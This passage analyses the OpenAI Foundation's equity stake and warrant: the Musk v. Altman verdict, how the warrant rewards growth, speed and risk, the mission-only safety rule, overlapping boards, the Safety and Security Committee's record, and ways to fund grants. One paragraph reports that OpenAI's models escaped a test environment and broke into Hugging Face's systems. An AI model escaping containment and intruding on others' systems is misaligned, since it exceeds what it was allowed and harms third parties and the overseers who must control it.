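Independence would have affected the price. A separate charity with its own directors and bankers could have demanded to see the caps, argued for the high-profit forecast and refused a low offer. The nonprofit's actual directors were negotiating over a company they expected to keep running. But a charity with no ties to OpenAI would probably have been an ordinary investor, without the power to choose directors or stop a release. The coalition's proposal might have secured more money for charity but given up the control that critics such as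 Not For Private Gain were trying to save.

### *Musk v. Altman*

Musk's lawsuit allowed a court to examine what had happened to the charity's assets. He had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, and he accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of secretly turning it into a moneymaking business. The case went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026.

Musk testified that the for-profit had taken "the super majority of the value of the nonprofit", according to Daily Sabah's *Elon Musk spars with OpenAI attorney, grilled on AI profits*. Gulf News' *OpenAI co-founder under fire in Musk trial over $30 billion stake* reports Brockman's reply that OpenAI had created the best-resourced nonprofit in history, with more than $150 billion in equity. Both claims could be true, since a charity can be extremely rich and still have given up most of what it was owed.

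OpenAI's lawyer pressed Musk on earlier testimony that capped profits would not have broken the agreement to keep OpenAI a nonprofit. "It depends on how high the cap is," Musk answered, as quoted in Fortune's *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (2026). Whether the stake and warrant were a fair price also depends on how high the cap was.

Local News Matters reports that David Schizer, Musk's expert on nonprofit governance, testified that OpenAI's practices were inconsistent with nonprofit custom, and that OpenAI called the tax lawyer Daniel Hemel and two others to rebut him.

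The jury did not decide any of this because it found on May 18, after about two hours of deliberation, that Musk had sued too late. Timeliness was the first question on the verdict form, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that she dismissed the claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment as untimely, and that Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

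The verdict therefore doesn't support either side on the price. It also doesn't bind the attorneys general, who were not plaintiffs. Bonta promised not to object on the condition that OpenAI had left out no material facts, and he reserved all his rights. If the caps or the warrant's terms became public and showed that OpenAI's assurance that the deal was financially fair was wrong, California would have grounds to reopen the question.

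## What the terms reward: growth, speed and risk

The Foundation gains whenever OpenAI Group's share price rises, and because of the warrant it gains most from a very large rise before October 2040. If its Safety and Security Committee delays a release, the Foundation may become poorer.

### What each share price is worth to the Foundation

The table shows the Foundation's wealth in October 2040 if it sells no shares. It uses the 50% volatility estimate, which implies that the warrant covers shares worth about $70 billion at the closing price. It assumes a set price of exactly ten times the closing price. It leaves out dilution from the warrant's own shares, which would reduce the payoff by up to a quarter.

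| Share price, as a multiple of the closing price | Stake | Warrant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $130 billion | $0 | $130 billion |
| 5 | $650 billion | $0 | $650 billion |
| 10 | $1.30 trillion | $0 | $1.30 trillion |
| 15 | $1.95 trillion | $0.35 trillion | $2.30 trillion |
| 20 | $2.60 trillion | $0.70 trillion | $3.30 trillion |

Each time the share price rises by an amount equal to the closing price, the combined value of the Foundation's stake and warrant grows by $130 billion below the set price and $200 billion above it. Even at 20 times the closing price, the stake makes up most of that value, so the Foundation would have a strong reason to want a high share price even without the warrant.

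The warrant also has value before 2040, and that value moves with the share price. Under the Black–Scholes formula, the warrant gained or lost about 53.5 cents at the end of 2025 for every dollar's change in the value of the shares it covers, which were then worth about $75 billion. A 1% fall in the share price would therefore have reduced the warrant's value by $75 billion × 1% × 0.535, or about $0.4 billion. The same fall would have reduced the value of the stake, listed at $140.2 billion in the tax filing that Slashdot describes, by about $1.4 billion.

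| Loss from a 1% fall in the share price | End of 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stake | $1.4 billion | $2.8 billion |
| Warrant (estimate) | $0.4 billion | $1.0 billion |

The warrant loses about 1.5% of its value when the shares lose 1%. At the November 2026 price, a 1% fall in the shares costs the Foundation nearly $4 billion across its equity stake and warrant.

### Why the warrant rewards risk

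Suppose the company must choose between two plans late in the warrant's term. The safe plan would certainly leave the share price at 10 times its closing level. The risky plan would be equally likely to leave it at 5 or 15 times that level.

The stake is worth $1.3 trillion on average under either plan. The warrant pays nothing under the safe plan. Under the risky plan, it has an even chance of paying $350 billion or nothing, so it is worth $175 billion on average.

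Under the formula, a smaller increase in volatility, from 50% to 60%, raises the value of a warrant on one share from 0.36 to 0.51 of a share, or by about 40%. That would add $11 billion to a warrant worth $26.8 billion. The Foundation could gain from a strategy that made the shares this much more volatile even if it also lowered their price by up to about 6%.

Much of that gain comes from outcomes in which the share price rises more than a hundredfold. If those outcomes are excluded, the same increase in volatility adds only about 13% to the warrant's value, and the Foundation could tolerate a fall in the share price of no more than about 2%. The incentive to take risks for their own sake is therefore probably much weaker than the incentive to raise the share price.

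### A delayed release

OpenAI delayed its Astra model twice in 2026. In August it said it could not rule out that the model had critical cyber capabilities, and it slowed development until it had the right safeguards (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). On September 28 it held back a version called GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised security concerns. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026).

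The company lowered its target valuation that autumn, but investors had several other reasons for caution, so it is unclear how much of the cut was due to the delay.

A worked example therefore has to assume how a delay would affect the share price. Suppose the committee holds back a model for three months and the share price falls 5% from its November 2026 level.

| | Before the delay | After the delay | Loss |
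|---|---|---|---|
| Stake | $276 billion | $262 billion | $14 billion |
| Warrant (estimate) | $69 billion | $64 billion | $5 billion |
| Total | $345 billion | $326 billion | $19 billion |

Whether the loss lasts depends on why the price fell. If customers buy the model three months later, the shares should recover, and the Foundation loses money only if it sells some in the meantime or the company issues new ones at the low price. If they sign long contracts with a rival instead, the loss may be permanent. A delay can also raise the share price, for example by preventing an accident that would have driven customers away.

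The same delay could matter much more near the warrant's expiry. Suppose that in September 2040 the shares trade at 9.5 times the closing price and a new model would lift them to 11 times. If the company releases the model at once, the warrant pays about $70 billion. If the committee holds the model until December, the warrant expires worthless about two months before the shares reach that price. Measuring the price as an average over a year or more would reduce this effect.

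### What stock options do to executives

Most research on this kind of incentive concerns chief executives whose pay includes stock options. Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2006), in *Managerial Incentives and Risk-Taking*, studied large US companies from 1992 to 2002. They calculated how much each chief executive's wealth would grow if the company's shares became more volatile and, separately, if the share price rose. Executives with more to gain from volatility spent more on research and less on buildings and equipment. Their companies also borrowed more and concentrated on fewer lines of business.

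Risky companies may choose to pay in options, so a correlation alone doesn't show that options cause risk-taking. Coles and colleagues tried to allow for this statistically. *How Do Quasi-Random Option Grants Affect CEO Risk-Taking?* (Shue and Townsend, 2017) used a cleaner method. Many companies set option grants in multi-year plans, so an executive's grant can jump when a new plan begins, regardless of the company's prospects at the time. Shue and Townsend found that a 10% increase in new options raised the volatility of the company's shares by 2.8% to 4.2%, mainly because the company borrowed more.

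Hayes, Lemmon and Qiu (2012) found less of an effect. A change in US accounting rules in 2005 led companies to cut option pay sharply, but they showed little sign of investing or borrowing more cautiously afterwards. Options probably encourage some executives to take risks, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

The Foundation's directors are in a different position because they don't own the warrant. Board members of a tax-exempt charity can't take a share of its earnings for themselves, as The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders* points out. If the warrant paid $700 billion, the directors would receive none of it. The effect Shue and Townsend found also came mostly from borrowing, which has little to do with whether a model is safe to release.

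Some directors have other financial ties to the company. Tech Brew's *Altman's day in court* reports that Altman admitted at the Musk trial that he has an indirect stake through the startup incubator Y Combinator's investment. Directors may also enjoy running a larger charity, as executives often enjoy running a larger company. These motives could lead directors to favor a higher share price, but the option studies can't measure how strong they are in people who collect none of the payoff.

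The studies may apply better to the company's own staff, many of whom own shares. Josh Achiam, its chief futurist, testified that his stake was worth more than $50 million, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Ordinary shares lack the warrant's special reward for risk, but their holders still gain when the price rises. Staff also make many safety decisions before any director sees them.

### The argument about speed

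Not For Private Gain argued in November 2025 that a tenfold trigger with a 15-year limit gives the nonprofit a reason to favor speed when caution might serve the public better. It warned that this could bias the Safety and Security Committee's decisions about releasing models.

The deadline matters because growth after October 2040 adds to the value of the stake but not to that of the warrant. The next table assumes that the share price grows steadily from closing and shows how the warrant's payoff changes if the company loses some of the time before the deadline.

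| Yearly growth in the share price | No delay | Three months of growth lost | One year of growth lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | $38 billion | $9 billion | $0 |
| 20% | $378 billion | $330 billion | $199 billion |
| 25% | $1.29 trillion | $1.18 trillion | $0.89 trillion |

At 20% annual growth, a one-year delay cuts the warrant's payoff by nearly half. The stake would be worth about 17% less in October 2040 than it would without the delay, but it would reach that higher value a year later.

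Not For Private Gain is therefore right about the direction of the incentive. But the table exaggerates its effect on a typical release, because holding back one model for a few weeks doesn't stop all of the company's growth. The pressure would be greater on decisions that slow the whole business, such as a long pause in training.

The largest conflict would come from a promise in the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles that the restructuring agreements require the company to adopt. The Charter commits OpenAI to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that shares its values and comes close to building AGI first. Keeping the promise could destroy much of the stake's value and leave the warrant worthless. Not For Private Gain notes that the promise does not legally bind the company because it is not in the certificate of incorporation.

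### Whether the fear of disaster is enough

A defender of the terms could reply that a 15-year horizon discourages recklessness. OpenAI describes the Foundation's equity as aligning "long-term incentives around impact and growth". An accident that ruined the company in 2030 would wipe out everything the Foundation had gained from earlier releases. A warrant that expired after two years would be much worse, because a dangerous product might not cause visible harm in that time.

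The reply is a strong one, but the Foundation could fear ruin and still accept a lot of risk. Suppose a release would raise the share price by 5% if all went well but might instead destroy the company. If the Foundation cared only about its average wealth and owned only the stake, it would accept up to a 4.8% chance of destroying the company. With the warrant, it would accept up to 5.1%. The warrant makes little difference here, but the public would probably not accept anything close to a one in 20 chance of an accident that large.

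The share price also reflects only harm that the company pays for. If criminals used a model to shut down hospitals and the courts did not hold the company liable, patients would suffer most of the harm. The Foundation's financial interest gives it a reason to prevent accidents that hurt the company, but much less reason to prevent harm to everyone else. The warrant's long horizon also offers less protection as time passes, because by 2038 the warrant will have only two years left.

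### Whether a rich charity still wants more

The warrant pays only when the stake is already worth more than $1.3 trillion, and an extra billion dollars would then matter much less to the Foundation than it does today. A charity that valued every doubling of its wealth equally would reject the risky plan described earlier. It would value an even chance of $650 billion or $2.3 trillion the same as a certain $1.22 trillion, which is less than the $1.3 trillion the safe plan offers.

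If the directors do think this way, this is a good answer to the worry that the warrant encourages gambling, but a weaker one to the worry about speed. A charity that cares more about avoiding large losses than about extra gains has reason to fear a long delay, which could cause such a loss. If holding back a model made it hard for the company to pay for the chips and data centers it has ordered, cautious directors might favor releasing it to protect the Foundation's assets.

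### Whether wealth serves the mission

OpenAI responds that a richer Foundation can give more away. It predicted "historic levels of community impact" when it announced the planned stake, and Altman made a similar argument at the trial, according to KTVU.

The incentive might be hard to resist because more money could do more good. A director would know that hoping to get rich from a release was improper, but could see the same release as part of the job if the money would pay for medical research. The director could then count the $19 billion lost in the example above as treatments that patients will never get.

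The argument works only if the extra grants do more good than the release does harm. Directors can put a dollar figure on the Foundation's shares, but nobody can do that with much confidence for the harm a new model might cause. Directors may therefore give the share value too much weight because it is easier to measure.

### The mission-only rule

The restructuring agreements address the conflict by requiring the company's board to consider only the mission on safety and security issues. Paragraph 8 of the California Attorney General's memorandum bars the board from considering "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest" on these issues. The rule also covers everything members of the Safety and Security Committee do and decide.

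The Foundation is itself a stockholder, so the rule most naturally means that directors must ignore any money the Foundation would lose from a delay. A director might argue that money for the Foundation is part of the mission, because its grants for AI safety help AGI benefit humanity. The rule does not expressly exclude that argument, but accepting it would leave the rule with little effect, since directors could then count almost any gain in the share price in favor of a release.

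It is also unclear which decisions the rule covers. Not For Private Gain found in September 2026 that OpenAI had not publicly explained which decisions it treats as safety and security issues. A launch date, a testing budget or a military contract could each count as a commercial or a safety decision. The rule does not explicitly cover lobbying, where the company's commercial interests may also conflict with the mission.

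Paragraph 8 is addressed to the company's board, but many safety decisions start below board level. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy for handling severe risks from its models, an internal group of company leaders recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and the committee oversees those decisions. People who own shares may therefore have settled most of a question before it reaches those who must ignore the share price.

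The rule is hard to enforce because it restricts only directors' reasons for a decision and leaves the decision itself to them. The attorneys general can intervene if the committee allows a dangerous model to be released for commercial reasons, but directors would be unlikely to record such reasons. Not For Private Gain rates the company "potentially noncompliant" with the rule because of security incidents, but these may reflect poor judgment rather than concern for the share price.

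Still, the rule gives a director who wants to delay a release a complete legal defense against shareholders who complain about the cost. Directors of an ordinary PBC would have to weigh that cost. The rule therefore protects directors who already want to be cautious much more than it restrains those who don't.

### The overlap between the boards

Nearly all the people who apply the rule for the Foundation also help run the company. In July 2026 David Vélez, head of the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, head of the bank BNY, joined both boards. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) connects their appointment with a possible stock market listing in 2027. Not For Private Gain notes that both banks are significant OpenAI customers.

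The restructuring agreements gave OpenAI until late October 2026 to have a second director, besides the chair of the Safety and Security Committee, who sits only on the Foundation's board. It appears to have met that deadline. Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026) dates the appointment of the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano to September 9. The Foundation said he would join its board and the committee, and attend the company's board meetings only as a non-voting observer. It did not explicitly say that he filled the required seat, but his role fits the requirement.

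| Date | Foundation directors | Of whom also on the company's board |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 8 | 7 |
| July 2026 | 10 | 9 |
| September 2026 | 11 | 9 |

These counts assume that nobody left either board. OpenAI had said that an existing director would leave the company's board, which would have reduced the overlap to six. It added a newcomer instead, so more people now sit on both boards than at closing.

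Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, from 2017 to 2021. When he joined the board, he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. A board chosen only to protect the share price would probably not have picked him. But he and the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, hold only two of the board's 11 votes. As company directors, the other nine must weigh shareholders' returns in ordinary business but ignore them on questions of safety, perhaps in the same meeting. Not For Private Gain doubts that even conscientious directors can do this consistently. Transformer says the Foundation's directors largely defer to Altman.

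A fully separate board would solve only part of the problem. Its members would have no duty to the company, but they would still be responsible for a charity whose assets were almost entirely OpenAI shares. They might even pay closer attention to the value of those shares. Selling some of the shares would reduce this remaining conflict, which new directors alone cannot do.

### The Safety and Security Committee's record

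The committee became an independent oversight committee of the nonprofit's board in September 2024, with Kolter as chair, according to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). Under the restructuring agreements, it can halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. According to Tyler Whitmer's interview with 80,000 Hours, the committee has real power but may lack the will to use it.

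Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, gave the best public evidence on that point when he testified in *Musk v. Altman* in May 2026. He said the committee had formally requested model delays twice and had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review. Not For Private Gain reports that he also said the committee had met no pushback. Asked about the broader accusation, he said that in his experience OpenAI had not put profit ahead of safety.

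So the committee does use its power. But Kolter was a witness for OpenAI, and his account leaves out which models the committee delayed, for how long and why. A lack of pushback could mean that the company respects the committee, or that the delays were too short to matter much. It is also unclear when the committee made the two requests. If they came before October 2025, the nonprofit did not yet have its present stake or the warrant.

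The committee faced a harder test in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI told Fortune that the committee was overseeing its review of the incident (*AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has*, 2026). It is not publicly known whether anyone had told the committee about earlier failures to contain the models.

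The intrusion happened during testing, before any decision about release, which suggests that the committee may need to monitor more than launches. Its members serve part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization", even though the nonprofit's committee can overrule the company on safety.

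OpenAI did slow down afterward. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published in August, cited both the intrusion and the early evidence about Astra's abilities. OpenAI accepted these delays while preparing to raise money, which counts against the idea that it always puts its share price first. But after a public security failure, slowing down may also have been the best way to protect the share price.

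Neither Kolter's testimony nor the intrusion shows what part the Foundation's stake played in anyone's decisions. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose when and how the committee has delayed or halted models. Outsiders could use the dates to check whether the committee delays models less often when the company is raising money.

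## Turning shares into grants

Selling shares would make the Foundation's wealth depend less on the company's share price. It is also the most likely way for the Foundation to pay for large grants, because the shares bring in no income.

### Ways to raise cash

The table compares six ways of getting $1 billion to the Foundation. It uses the November 2026 estimate of a 22.1% stake worth $276 billion, and assumes 8% interest on a loan.

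| Method | Cost of raising $1 billion | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Sell to private investors | 0.36% of the Foundation's shares | Finding buyers at the full price |
| Sell to the company (a buyback) | 0.36% of the Foundation's shares | The company needs its cash |
| Borrow against the shares | $80 million a year in interest | The lender may demand more shares as security if the price falls |
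| Receive a dividend | $4.5 billion of the company's cash, since every owner gets a share | The company is losing money |
| Receive a gift from the company | A fall of about $0.2 billion in the stake's value | Other owners bear the rest of the cost |
| Sell after a stock market listing | 0.36% of the Foundation's shares | Restrictions on insiders |

The Foundation could also give shares directly to other charities, which would then have to find buyers themselves.

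The Foundation can't expect to rely on dividends for income soon, because OpenAI Group is still losing money. Observers sometimes compare it to Denmark's Novo Nordisk Foundation, which controls a profitable drug company that pays dividends. According to Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026), the Danish foundation makes large and predictable grants every year.

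A buyback is more realistic. In August 2026 the company bought about $7 billion of shares from current and former employees at a valuation of $852 billion, according to CTech's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain*. The offer was limited to them, so the Foundation apparently sold nothing. If the company had split the $7 billion among all shareholders in proportion to their holdings, the Foundation would have received about $1.6 billion, more than the minimum it planned to spend in a year.

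It isn't publicly clear which method the Foundation has used. It began 2025 with about $14 million, according to the New York Times report on Slashdot, and awarded about $41 million in grants that year. At least $27 million must have come from somewhere else, unless some of the grants were still unpaid in December. Public donations are an unlikely source, since OpenAI's 2024 tax return shows only $4,433 in contributions. A gift from the company is the simplest explanation. The Foundation paid out far more in 2026, and may have sold shares or borrowed to do it. Its next tax return should help settle the question, because the form lists gifts and sales of securities separately.

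### Limits on selling

The restructuring agreements appear to let the Foundation sell ordinary shares freely as long as it keeps the Class N stock, but OpenAI's shareholder agreements may be stricter. Private companies often reserve the right to block a sale, or to buy the shares themselves at the price an outsider has offered. The shareholder agreements would show whether the Foundation faces such terms.

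A listing would remove the problem of finding buyers but add other limits. US securities rules would probably treat the Foundation as an affiliate of the company, because it appoints the directors. In any three months, an affiliate can generally sell up to 1% of the company's shares or an average week's trading volume, whichever is greater. To sell more, it has to register an offering. At the November valuation, 1% of the company is worth $12.5 billion, far more than the Foundation would need to sell to cover spending of $1 billion a year.

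The ban on insider trading would matter more. Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, where they may learn of a failed safety test or a weak quarter before investors do. Insiders usually deal with this by fixing the dates and amounts of their sales months in advance. The Foundation could do the same, and publishing the schedule would also reassure buyers that its sales didn't signal bad news.

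### Promises and payments

When the recapitalization closed, Taylor announced an initial $25 billion commitment to health and "technical solutions to AI resilience", meaning practical work to reduce AI's risks and increase its benefits. The announcement included no timetable, and OpenAI declined to give one to the Chronicle of Philanthropy.

In March 2026, Taylor said in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that the Foundation expected to spend at least $1 billion over the next year on life sciences, jobs, AI resilience and community programs. Only some of that money counts toward the $25 billion. ITHome reports that by early December the Foundation had approved $1 billion of grants in eight months and paid out hundreds of millions.

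| Promise or payment | Amount | Share of $167 billion (end of 2025) | Share of $276 billion (November 2026 estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment of October 2025 | $25 billion | 15% | 9% |
| Grants in 2025 | $41 million | 0.025% | 0.015% |
| Plan for the year from March 2026 | At least $1 billion | 0.6% | 0.36% |
| Approved in eight months of 2026 | $1 billion | 0.6% | 0.36% |
| Paid in 2026 | Hundreds of millions | Under 0.6% | Under 0.36% |

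The $167 billion probably includes the warrant, but the $276 billion doesn't. Adding the warrant's estimated value to the $276 billion would lower the percentages in the last column by about a fifth.

The Foundation approved its first $1 billion well within the year it had allowed. Payments are behind approvals, but that is normal for a grantmaker that pays in installments. The larger $25 billion commitment looks much less impressive. At $1 billion a year, the Foundation would need at least 25 years to spend it. The commitment is also a fixed sum, while the stake has gained about $146 billion on paper since closing, so the commitment has fallen from 19% of the stake's value to 9%.

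In 2024, when the charity was small, it gave away $7.6 million, a third of its assets at the start of the year. A charity can give away a large share of its wealth much more easily when that wealth is cash.

### Where the money went

Nearly all of the 2025 money came from one program, the People-First AI Fund. It gave $40.5 million to 208 US nonprofits for work such as technology training for young people, mental health support for veterans and AI literacy, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025). Inside Philanthropy (2026) reports that the fund gave another $9.5 million in June 2026 and planned to give $50 million more later in the year.

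Don Howard, who runs the California grantmaker James Irvine Foundation, told the Chronicle of Philanthropy that the first round was "an embarrassingly small amount of money". But the fund did support some of its critics. PICO California, a community organizing network that belongs to the EyesOnOpenAI coalition, was due to receive $450,000 with no special restrictions on advocacy, and planned to stay in the coalition.

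AI resilience can have received at most about $1 million in 2025, because community grants left only that much for other programs. ITHome's $1 billion figure for 2026 covers all the programs, so AI resilience's share is unknown. The OpenAI Foundation lists AI resilience as one of three priority programs, and OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba leads it. Its first areas are the effects of AI on children, protection against biological threats, and the safety of AI models, so a total for the program would not show how much the Foundation spends on model safety, the area most closely related to the company's own risks.

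That part includes independent testing of AI models. A tester that depends on the Foundation for money may hesitate to publish results that damage the Foundation's main asset. Long grants with no conditions on publication would reduce the problem.

The Foundation may also pay for things the company would otherwise have paid for itself. In June 2026 it became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that will help American workers adapt to AI. Not For Private Gain notes that Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared to contribute through their businesses. If OpenAI Group would have contributed in the Foundation's place, the grant saved the company money without adding to charitable giving.

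At the *Musk v. Altman* trial, Taylor explained that the nonprofit had no staff for AI safety research because it was a "grantmaking organization." Even as a grantmaker, the Foundation started slowly. It had one employee in 2024 and spent $14,076 on pay and benefits that year. It made its first full-time hires in March 2026, nearly five months after the recapitalization, and still had no chief executive in September.

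### Why the 5% rule does not apply

Most large US grantmakers are private foundations, which typically get their money from one family or company. A private foundation must pay out about 5% of the value of its investments each year. Five percent of $167 billion is $8.35 billion, more than eight times the minimum in the Foundation's March plan. Five percent of $276 billion is $13.8 billion.

A private foundation, together with its directors and major donors, also generally can't own more than 20% of a company's voting stock. The tax rules normally measure voting stock by its power to elect directors, which the Foundation's Class N stock carries. Even if the Foundation sold every ordinary share in its 22.1% stake, it could still exceed the limit. The rule would therefore threaten the Foundation's control of the company more than its ownership of shares. The tax code has exceptions for businesses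 closely related to a foundation's charitable purpose, and OpenAI would presumably try to use them.

Despite its name, the Foundation files as a public charity, so neither rule applies. Ellen Aprill's *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* explains how the Foundation continued to qualify after the recapitalization.

The 2024 return shows which test the charity used. At least a third of its financial support over five years had to come from the public. Between 2020 and 2024 it received $7.69 million in donations that counted as public, out of total support of $8.87 million:

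*$7.69 million ÷ $8.87 million = 86.75%*

The rest was interest and similar income. The test does not depend on the size of a charity's assets, so a few million dollars of old donations can qualify a charity with $167 billion as "publicly supported".

### How each source of cash affects the tax status

The calculation excludes profit from selling shares, but dividends and interest increase total support and not public support. Gifts from a single private donor count as public support only up to 2% of total support. The next table shows the 2020–2024 figures with various kinds of income added.

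| Extra income | Public share of support |
|---|---|
| None | 86.75% |
| $1 billion profit from selling shares | 86.75% |
| $40 million of interest (4% on $1 billion of cash) | 16% |
| $221 million, the Foundation's part of a $1 billion dividend | 3% |
| $1 billion gift from the company | 3% |

A charity that falls below a third but stays above 10% can still qualify if it shows that it is set up to attract public support. A charity below 10% fails the test. Passing in one year also covers the next, so the Foundation's 2024 result qualifies it through 2025. To qualify for 2026, it must pass in either 2025 or 2026, unless it qualifies as a public charity in some other way.

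These rules favor share sales over dividends and large gifts from the company. They also discourage the Foundation from selling long before it needs the money. Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that EyesOnOpenAI plans to press the Foundation to diversify in case AI valuations collapse. If the Foundation sold $100 billion of shares and bought a mixed portfolio that paid 1% a year in dividends, it would receive $1 billion a year in investment income and need about $500 million a year in public support to pass the test. It could choose investments that pay little income, but that would rule out most bonds and many ordinary shares.

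If the Foundation failed the test and became a private foundation, it would have to pay out 5% a year, which many of its critics would welcome. But it might also have to give up the Class N stock, which gives it the control that other critics fought for it to keep.

### The case for selling now

If the share price grows at an annual rate *g* for *n* years, each dollar of shares the Foundation keeps will become (1 + *g*)*ⁿ* dollars. Selling shares to make grants now therefore makes sense if a dollar of grants today does more good than (1 + *g*)*ⁿ* dollars of grants *n* years later.

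| Yearly growth in the share price | Wait of 3 years | Wait of 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 10% | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| 20% | 1.7 | 6.2 |

AI resilience could easily pass the three-year test if AGI is close, because research on controlling dangerous systems is worth most before those systems exist. Not For Private Gain points out that Altman expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026, and calls it surprising that the Foundation planned to spend less than 1% of its assets during such a period. Anyone who shares Altman's forecast would find this criticism hard to answer. A director who thinks AGI is decades away could defend spending more slowly, but would then have less reason to expect the enormous growth that makes holding the shares attractive.

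The case for spending quickly is weaker in medicine, because better AI may make research cheaper, so a dollar could buy more in 2030 than today. But patients who need a treatment now can't wait. The Foundation could reasonably spend its AI resilience money first and spread the health money over a longer period.

Selling shares also protects the Foundation's existing promises against a fall in the share price. The table compares raising the whole $25 billion now with raising it after a change in the share price. It starts from the $276 billion stake and leaves out the warrant, taxes and any discount on the sale.

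| Later change in the share price | Stake left if the Foundation sells $25 billion now | Stake left if it raises $25 billion later |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles | $502 billion | $527 billion |
| No change | $251 billion | $251 billion |
| Falls by half | $126 billion | $113 billion |
| Falls by 90% | $25 billion | $3 billion |

If the share price doubles, selling early leaves the Foundation with about 5% less than if it had waited. If the price falls by 90% and the Foundation has waited, it would have to sell almost all of its stake to keep its promise. Selling early is therefore cheap insurance against a large fall, although the Foundation would have to invest the cash carefully to protect its tax status.

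The warrant strengthens the case for selling ordinary shares. The Foundation could sell much of its stake and still receive a large payment from the warrant if the share price rose far above the set price. The warrant doesn't protect against a fall in the share price, but selling shares reduces that risk.

### The case for holding

The Foundation has gained a lot so far by holding its shares. If it had sold $1 billion of them at the August buyback price, it would have missed a gain of about $450 million by November. If it had sold heavily in 2025, it would have had much less to give in 2026.

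But one good year is weak evidence about the next 14. A fair share price already reflects the growth investors expect, and an owner with nearly all its wealth in one company takes a risk it could avoid by owning many. Keeping all the shares makes sense only if the directors have good reason to think they are too cheap, or if selling would cost too much.

Spending billions well is also difficult, especially for a new organization. Jacob Trefethen, who leads the life sciences program, previously oversaw more than $500 million of science and health grants at Coefficient Giving. At a 5% payout, the Foundation would give away more than 25 times that amount every year. The difficulty is a good reason to increase grants over several years, but it doesn't explain the lack of a timetable. The Foundation could promise to reach 5% by a certain date and report its progress.

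Such a payout need not shrink the Foundation. Suppose the share price grows 10% a year and the Foundation sells 5% of its remaining shares at the start of each year for 14 years. It would give away about $260 billion and still hold $510 billion at the end, compared with about $1.05 trillion if it sold nothing. If the price stayed flat, with the same sales, it would give away about $141 billion and have $135 billion left.

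The practical obstacle is the size of the market. The first year's sales would total $13.8 billion, more than the company raised in the first part of its November round. Until the company goes public, it and the Foundation would be seeking money from many of the same investors, and a large sale by the Foundation could lower the price the company gets for new shares. The directors who sit on both boards would have to decide which seller goes first. Waiting might make sense for the charity, since shares sold in a weak market would fetch a poor price, but the delay would also suit the company.
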